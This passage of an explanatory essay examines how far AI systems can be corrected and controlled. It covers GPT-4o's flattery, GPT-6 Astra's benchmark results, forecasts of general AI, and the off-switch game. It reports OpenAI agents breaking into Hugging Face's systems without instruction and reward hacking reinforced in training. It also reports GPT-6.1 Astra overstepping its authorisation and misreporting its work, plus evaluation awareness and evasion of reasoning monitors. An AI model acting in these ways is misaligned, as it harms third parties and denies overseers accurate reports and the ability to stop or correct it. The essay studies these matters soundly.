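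Boyd Kane argues in *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* that people misjudge AI because they apply sensible lessons from ordinary software to it. They know that bugs can be disastrous, but also that engineers can find and fix them. Kane thinks the second lesson fails for AI, because its faults usually come from training data that nobody could read in full. One popular dataset contains about 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person more than 85,000 years to read.

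Kane also argues that a developer who has retrained a misbehaving model knows only that the fault is gone for the prompts they tried. Betley and colleagues made models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger would find nothing wrong.

Kane overstates some contrasts. Betley and colleagues traced misaligned answers to 6,000 known examples by training other models without them, although Kane's essay claims that nobody can trace a model's mistake to any part of its training data. OpenAI also identified a plausible cause of the flattery within a week. But finding causes takes experiments, which usually give probabilities, while reading code can give a definite answer.

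David Manheim went further in an essay called *AI is not software*. He argued that a model's output depends on numbers no human has chosen or even seen, so the model is no more software than a wedding photo is, though both need software to run. Readers objected that running a model is executing code, and that plenty of ordinary software is also unpredictable and hard to fix. One suggested that an AI system is software in roughly the way that a human is chemistry. Manheim quoted this approvingly in a follow-up, *Technologies and Terminology*, and conceded that he had misstated his case.

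The chemistry comparison seems right. A doctor sometimes needs a blood test, but would learn little from one about why a patient keeps quarrelling with his brother. Likewise, OpenAI's engineers would have learned little about GPT-4o's flattery from the code that multiplied its parameters.

One of Manheim's readers made a more practical objection. Engineers can surround an unreliable model with ordinary code that takes over when the risk is high, as makers of self-driving cars do. The interlock that would have protected the Therac-25's patients works on the same principle, and the method doesn't require anyone to understand the model. It works best when a simple measurement, such as the distance to the car in front, can identify the danger. GPT-4o's fault was in the wording of its advice, and no simple measurement separates encouragement from dangerous flattery. The safeguard would probably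 need its own trained model to judge the answers.

### An ordinary quality failure?

On one reading, the GPT-4o episode was just a bad product update. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's second account of it to a good report on a service outage, except that this one was about a "personality bug". OpenAI noticed the fault, withdrew the update, explained what it thought had gone wrong and promised better tests.

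Readable code is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick correction. GPT-4o's behaviour was not written down anywhere, yet OpenAI had restored the old model about five days after it began releasing the new one. Regulators took twenty months to get the Therac-25 out of routine use, although people could read its code.

But OpenAI acted quickly partly because the fault happened to be obvious. Hundreds of millions of people could see the flattery, and by 30 April Willison had heard from several journalists about it. A milder version might have stayed in place, because users in the trial had liked the update, the tests had not revealed a problem, and people don't tend to report slightly excessive praise.

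Other faults are harder to see. Wang and colleagues trained a model on programming problems in a way that led it to cheat. Their main test for misalignment detected none, but other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. If they had relied on the main test alone, they would have had no reason to restore an earlier version.

OpenAI also had a good version to restore, and it ran ChatGPT on computers it controlled. A company that discovers a fault after several updates may find that all its recent versions share it. The developers of the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied had published the models' parameters, and a developer that does this can't withdraw the copies other people have downloaded. GPT-4o couldn't prevent its own replacement, but an agent with access to its developer's systems might be able to.

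The episode is evidence that a company can train and test a model in good faith and still release behaviour it did not want. Correcting it depended on people noticing the behaviour, recognising it as a fault and still having a better version of the model to go back to. The episode did not threaten anyone's control of the future, and it is poor evidence that trained models generally cannot be corrected.

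## GPT-6 Astra: how close AI is to outmatching people across domains

GPT-4o was already a general system, since it used the same parameters to flatter a user's business plan, translate a letter or write a program. AlphaZero was stronger than any human, but only at board games. The comparison with the gorillas requires a system that is both broad and strong, and OpenAI claimed to have roughly that in GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

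Astra's results understate what the best models could do by the end of the year, because newer models have already overtaken it on some tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI announced a successor to Astra eight days later in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says the new Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the old one on a test of professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which collects the companies' own figures, lists a score of 53.9 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on AutomationBench, another test of professional work. The September Astra scored 41.4 per cent.

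### Mathematics, puzzles, computer use and security

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists results on dozens of tests. The table below gives five of them, with the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. OpenAI ran four of the five tests itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that created ARC-AGI-3, ran that test and described it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
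|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with answers a computer can check | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it | 62.7% or 99.9% | 7.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out jobs in ordinary computer software, with credit for partial success | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in a piece of software into a working attack | 100% | 78.5% |
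| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, using only flaws from the previous three months | 39.0% | 5.5% |

A near-perfect score on FrontierMath mostly means that the test has become too easy to rank the best models. New results are better evidence of mathematical strength because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Primes such as 11 and 13 are only 2 apart, and mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240. Astra helped produce a proof, published by OpenAI, that lowers it to 186.

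Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, so the share of jobs it finished may be lower. It took roughly 40 minutes per job, about half as long as its predecessor.

OpenAI ran the security tests without the safeguards it adds for customers, and the version it sells refuses to write such attacks. The perfect score on ExploitBench should be discounted somewhat, because Astra's training data may have included descriptions of the old flaws. OpenAI made the second version of the test, which uses newer flaws, for this reason. Astra's score fell to 39 per cent on that version, though the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. That is still seven times its predecessor's score, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

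AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, but Astra does all of the above with one set of parameters. But it isn't the best at everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 57.2 per cent with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent.

### Two scores on the same games

Of the five tests, ARC-AGI-3 is the most interesting for judging general capability because it is meant to measure learning rather than knowledge. The player gets no instructions. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover by trial what the controls do, what counts as winning and what the guards do. The score depends on whether the player finishes the game and how few moves it needs.

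A model plays through a harness, an ordinary program that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves, much as the loop program does in Codex. ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes, so the model loses the reasoning behind its last move unless it wrote that reasoning down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense the conversation when it grows too long.

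Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the first harness and 99.9 per cent with the second. The amount of reasoning mattered much less than the memory. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to "none".

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score in the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. In the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is the fair figure to compare with Sol's and is still about eight times as high.

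The lower score is better for comparing companies, but the higher one is closer to how customers use the model. The higher score also matters more for safety, because anyone who wants the most out of a model will give it a memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. With the two memory settings on and no change to its parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. A regulator who had tested Sol only with the official harness would have badly underestimated its abilities.

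ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who had not been selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it compared Astra's number of moves with the median among the people who finished. With the better memory, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. So it outplayed typical people, though this is no evidence that it would beat the best ones.

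ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has reached AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Arthur Samuel saw the same limit in games in 1959, although Astra, unlike his checkers program, had to work out the rules itself.

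### How long a task can be

Scores out of 100 stop being informative once models reach the top. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore measures the length of the tasks a model can do, using the method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, and works out how long each one typically takes. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

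GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

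*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. It estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours amounts to about eight doublings in roughly three years.

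Doublings of an AI's time horizon don't all represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. This means part of the growth since 2023 overstates how much AI improved. The later growth can't be dismissed for this reason, because beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were harder in the way METR had assumed.

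METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set has too few tasks that are long enough. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the estimated length depends on a handful of the longest ones or lies beyond them all, and one lucky success can move it by many hours. The "at least" in the figure for Mythos Preview is therefore important. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks but adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

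### Half the time and four times in five

Few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong. METR also gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and it is much shorter. A simplified curve shows why. Suppose that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. For a model with a time horizon h, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

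p = h / (h + t)

With a horizon of 16 hours, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. Its success rate rises to 67 per cent on 8-hour tasks and 80 per cent on 4-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person less than 10 minutes.

The curve is made up, but it is roughly right for Claude Mythos Preview. The writer Ramez Naam gives the model's 80 per cent horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take a great many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result.

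### Work without an answer key

METR's original tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can mark them. But most jobs depend on conversations from last month and on people who change their minds, and it is often unclear for a long time whether the work was any good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR's two-hour tasks are also comparable to what a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

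The November update tested judgement directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that training works best where a computer can mark the results, as in AlphaZero's games.

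OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of agents, which are more informative because nobody designed the tasks as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A follow-up in November estimated that the share of tasks agents finished alone rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

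Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do. He calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, agents could handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because an expert may do a task in as little as a tenth of the time that METR's paid professionals need. Even a tenth of the benchmark figures would still be three or four times too high. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may choose harder or vaguer ones as the agents improve, which would hide some progress. Naam adjusted for vague requests, but nobody knows how large the adjustment should be.

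His criticism is stronger about how capable AI is now than about how its abilities are changing. A success rate that doubles in seven months is fast progress. AI's help with research can also matter even if the AI doesn't work independently. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because AI assisted the staff, although Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

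Nearly all of these measurements leave out physical work. Astra can operate design software, but it has no hands, and a high score in a desktop program is weak evidence that a system could rewire a house or nurse a patient. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other fields, including self-driving cars. METR found similar exponential growth in those fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or more. With such a spread, AI would be well ahead of people at some jobs and nearly useless at others for years.

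### 2027 or 2050

Forecasts of general AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters have different achievements in mind.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes rapid progress in which AI soon takes over programming. The project has since revised its forecasts. Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, collects forecasts for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI, and the dates below are from July 2026. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

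| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI that can do software tasks that would take a person more than a year | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system that can pass for human in a typed conversation, do well on school-level tests and learn an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system that passes harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and can put together a model car | October 2032 |
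| FRI superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| FRI experts | The same | 2050 |

The two FRI dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80 per cent likely. The model car is the only item in the table that requires handling physical objects.

Nearly all of these dates could be right, because the forecasts define advanced AI differently. A system that chats convincingly and learns a video game might exist two decades before one that outdoes the best tenth of judges, teachers and diplomats, and FRI's definition requires AI to reach that level in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. An AI that could do a year's programming unaided would presumably speed up work on everything else, and people who expect one in 2027 rarely expect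 the rest to take until 2050.

Both ends of the range have some evidence against them. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI could do by late 2026. FRI says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further than any forecast in the table. She works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. She calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic keeps reinforcing itself, superintelligence could arrive within a year. She calls this the naive extrapolation, which seems right because it assumes that nothing else becomes the bottleneck once programming takes little effort. Judgement about which research to do is an obvious candidate.

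Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that present methods lead to general intelligence. LeCun told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system must learn how the physical world behaves, as a small child does, before it can plan well. Within days of Astra's launch, Marcus disputed that it was AGI. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against the view that such models only repeat what they have read, because Astra worked out games it had not seen before. The results do not refute LeCun's argument, because the games are small, have exact rules and take place entirely on a screen.

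### Which abilities would matter

In one way, the argument about losing control requires less of an AI system than any of these definitions does. An AI system could take power from people without being a good nurse or novelist, just as humans overtook gorillas without being able to climb as well. Carlsmith's version requires AI to be better than people only at the tasks that bring power, such as breaking into computers, making money, persuading people and running large projects.

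In other ways, the argument depends on more than any test has measured. The median member of the public is the wrong comparison, because people would resist through companies, police forces and armies, with AI systems of their own, and would change their methods when something went wrong. The guards in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules, and a mathematics problem does not change in response to attempts to solve it.

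Reliability matters more against such opponents. Suppose a plan for taking power has ten steps, each of which must work the first time. A system that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of completing the plan. At 50 per cent per step, the chance is about one in a thousand. But an agent can often try again, and thousands of copies can try in parallel, so this calculation underestimates the chance of success when a failed step has no consequences, as with the many attempted break-ins that go unnoticed. It is more accurate for steps such as bribing an official, where one failure can alert everyone.

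The evidence that AI could outmatch people is strongest in computer security. Without its safeguards, Astra could find unknown flaws and attack well-protected software, skills that help an AI system gain power and get past barriers. OpenAI's tests did not show that Astra outperforms the best human specialists, let alone a well-funded team of them. The evidence is weaker for long projects, since agents at OpenAI still failed about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person one working day. No one has yet shown that AI systems can pursue an aim for months while people work against them.

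A more relevant test would give an agent a modest sum of money and a year to build a business without human help. The agent would face competitors who knew about it and banks that checked its claims. Success would require planning, judgement and persuasion at the same time, and a computer could not grade it in advance, though it would not prove that AI could outmatch a government.

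## OpenAI's pauses of 2026: stopping and correcting an AI agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's response is a fairly well-documented case of a company trying to regain control of capable agents. OpenAI was slow to notice what the agents were doing. Stopping them was then relatively easy, but the company could not be sure afterwards that it had changed how its models behave.

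### Two months of missed signs

The first warnings came well before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw an agent going online without permission while the company was training new research models. Those leading the response to a related outage in early July did not realise how extensive the problem was, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

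Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its investigators discovered the next day, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

OpenAI already had monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning as it works and raise an alert if something looks wrong, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has since improved the monitors knowing what happened, and the next incident may look different.

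### What OpenAI could switch off at once

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. It also quarantined the parameters of the research model that had done most of the damage, and suspended research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It could do this because the models ran on its own computers and it had never released the research model. OpenAI mentions no agent that tried to prevent the shutdown in its account.

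OpenAI took much longer to decide what could safely restart, because it went through its research runs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a further pause in August, and the company stopped work again in September after another research model gained limited internet access.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What it did before restarting |
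|---|---|---|
| From July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Checked each run and isolated it more strictly |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reward-based training of its latest models intended for release | Strengthened its research systems and extended monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | Set new safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Repaired flaws, barred internet access and improved its shutdown systems |

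Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the July attack at between $4 million and $15 million. The monitoring is a continuing expense, and OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Under another OpenAI rule, when a monitor detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is better than waiting for proof of harm, which is roughly what AECL did with the Therac-25. But the alert itself may take another 30 minutes to arrive, and an agent can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

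Before the October restart, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, though this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

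Outside checking was incomplete too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had repaired all those that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, three months after stopping its agents, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about the agents' unauthorised activity and was still finding out what they had done.

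### What OpenAI had to retrain

Part of OpenAI's work was like recalling a faulty program, since the barriers around its agents were ordinary software that engineers could patch. But patching the barriers could not remove the agents' tendency to look for ways around them, because that tendency came from training.

OpenAI found that agents had cheated more and more at their tasks during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and agents working on those 198 contributed heavily to the attack.

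It is hard to train an agent to give up on an impossible task when only success is rewarded. Suppose a success scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. An honest agent that stops gets 0, while a trick that fools the grader one time in a hundred scores 0.01 on average, so training will gradually favour the trick. OpenAI's remedy is to grade how an agent did the task as well as whether it finished, and to reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely.

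That remedy can go too far. If stopping earns 0.2 points, an agent scores higher by stopping than by honestly attempting a task it would complete one time in ten, and customers would call such an agent lazy.

OpenAI had trouble with this balance in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September it said it would not release the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also gave inaccurate reports of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, but sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside services when this could be unsafe.

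OpenAI said it would look for the cause and keep refining the model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### How anyone could know the fault was gone

After the July attack, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

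Both results are improvements, but the first comes from a test designed around a known fault. The second covers more ordinary work, where the number of flags only halved.

Rare faults are also hard to find by testing. If a model oversteps its authority once in 1,000 jobs, 300 test jobs have a 74 per cent chance of revealing nothing (0.999³⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 test jobs. The fault in the Therac-25's counter was hard to find by testing too, but once engineers had read the code, they could see exactly when it would fail and why their repair would work. OpenAI has no equivalent way to confirm a repair to a model's behaviour.

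The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. But models sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its results establish. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in real use.

A correction may not last either. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at keeping within its limits. Ordinary software can also get worse between versions, but programmers can compare the code line by line to see what changed.

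OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more awareness that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

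Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone can't establish that, but they are also weak evidence that OpenAI has fixed the fault, since inaccurate reporting was one of its two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

### You can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched you off

OpenAI could pause its agents partly because they did nothing to prevent it. Several writers have argued that people can't count on this with a system that pursues a goal. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though it has no fear of death.

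Say the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will press its off switch. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch without losing points, its expected score is 1. A robot that always takes the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch.

The Therac-25 could not have resisted being unplugged in this way, because its program did not compare the likely results of different actions and so could not rate being unplugged as worse. A system has a reason to resist shutdown only if it chooses actions by their expected results, has information about its off switch and can affect whether it is used. AlphaZero chose moves by their expected results, but it had no information about its off switch and no way to affect its use.

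Omohundro argued in 2008 that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because a machine that is off usually achieves less. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, and both extended it to changes in a machine's goal. If people retrain the coffee robot to make tea, it will stop fetching coffee, so the retraining works against its current goal. This matters because companies rely on retraining as well as off switches to correct AI systems.

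Giving the robot points for being switched off would not reliably solve the problem. If it gets less than 1 point, it still does better by disabling the switch. If it gets more than 1, it does best by switching itself off and fetching nothing. At exactly 1 point it is indifferent, and a slight error in the figure would lead it to do one or the other.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed a different solution. Its robot tries to do what is best for a particular human but is unsure what that is. If the human reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the robot's plan is bad, so the robot can do better by not disabling the switch.

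The robot has three choices, set out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is deleting a folder of old files. There is a 70 per cent chance that the files are junk, in which case deleting them is worth 10 to the human. There is a 30 per cent chance that they include something important, in which case deleting them is worth −20. The human knows which it is. The expected values are:

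acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

switching itself off: 0

letting the human decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The human allows the deletion when the files are junk and stops it when they aren't. Stopping it in those 30 per cent of cases avoids a loss of 20, an average gain of 6 across all cases, which is the whole difference between 7 and 1.

If the robot is certain that the files are junk, acting and asking are both worth 10, so asking no longer has any advantage. If asking takes even a little time, acting at once is better.

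The advantage also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that the human decides wrongly, whether the files are junk or not. Letting the human decide is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e

If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 5.7, still far better than acting at once. At an error rate of 50 per cent the value is 0.5, which is worse than acting at once. The two options are equal at an error rate of 6/13, or about 46 per cent. This break-even rate is much lower when the robot is more confident.

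| Robot's probability that the files are junk | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a human who never errs | Human error rate at which asking stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | About 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | No advantage at any rate |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a more general version of the point in the last row. When the human is not perfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The uncertainty need not be large, but having some may not be enough to make the robot leave the switch alone.

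A robot that is 99 per cent sure will disregard a human who is wrong one time in twenty, even if the robot is sure for bad reasons and the human is right about the files. A well-designed robot would therefore have to be uncertain where it is likely to be wrong, which is harder than making it uncertain in general.

The game also assumes a robot that aims at the human's good, but developers can't simply write that aim into a trained model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a sensible target for designers, but their result doesn't mean that existing agents weigh their options this way.

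Even so, the arithmetic leads to roughly the advice OpenAI gives developers. GPT-6.2 Astra may wait for confirmation when a user's intention is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI suggests telling the model to carry on when a mistake would be reversible and to check before doing anything destructive. If the robot in the example could restore the files with a loss of only 1, acting at once would be worth 6.7 and asking would be worth 7. Asking would gain 0.3, but the interruption might well be a bigger loss to the user.

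### Does a machine need a drive to survive?

LeCun argues that intelligent machines would not protect themselves unless someone gave them a drive to do so. In a 2019 online debate with Russell about the coffee robot, he pointed out that the robot no longer has a reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

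A robot with a small task and a deadline, such as fetching coffee, has much less to gain from resisting people who try to stop it than one that runs a company indefinitely. But until the task is done, it may still have a reason to resist, and that could be when someone most needs to stop it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree with LeCun that machines have no built-in instinct for self-preservation. They say a machine's incentive to preserve itself comes from having any objective. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether designers can be trusted to add the right safeguards. LeCun's answer suits a machine whose designers write its goals, but OpenAI's training reinforced cheating in its research model even though OpenAI had not written that goal into it.

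The July attack provides some evidence for each side. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that would be useful to the group. Nobody had given them that aim, and Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted this kind of behaviour. But the agents might have been imitating hackers in their training data, and OpenAI reports no attempt to avoid being switched off, the behaviour LeCun doubts.

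### Did people simply misconfigure the system?

A more mundane reading is that people set up the tests badly in July and made a configuration error in September. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. OpenAI also ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on its products. It later found that using ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it in such tests.

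This is strong evidence that better precautions would have made the July attack much less likely. It also makes the episode a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will encounter such behaviour.

But a configuration error only explains why the agents were able to get out. An ordinary payroll program on a computer with an unguarded internet connection does not search for other companies' passwords. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security. This conclusion may partly serve OpenAI's interests, since a company might prefer a problem that the whole industry shares to one of its own making. The rise in cheating during training is better evidence of an alignment failure, because it began before the tests.

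GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior is harder to explain as a configuration error. OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved in tests, after weeks of work on its barriers and monitors. Better barriers would have reduced the damage such a model could do, but customers want agents that can use their email, files and accounts, and an agent with that access can overstep its authority without getting past any barrier.

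## The Post Office Horizon scandal: giving way to a computer's answer

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which caused trouble by getting around limits that people had set, an accounting program called Horizon ruined many lives because the people who relied on its figures assumed they were right.

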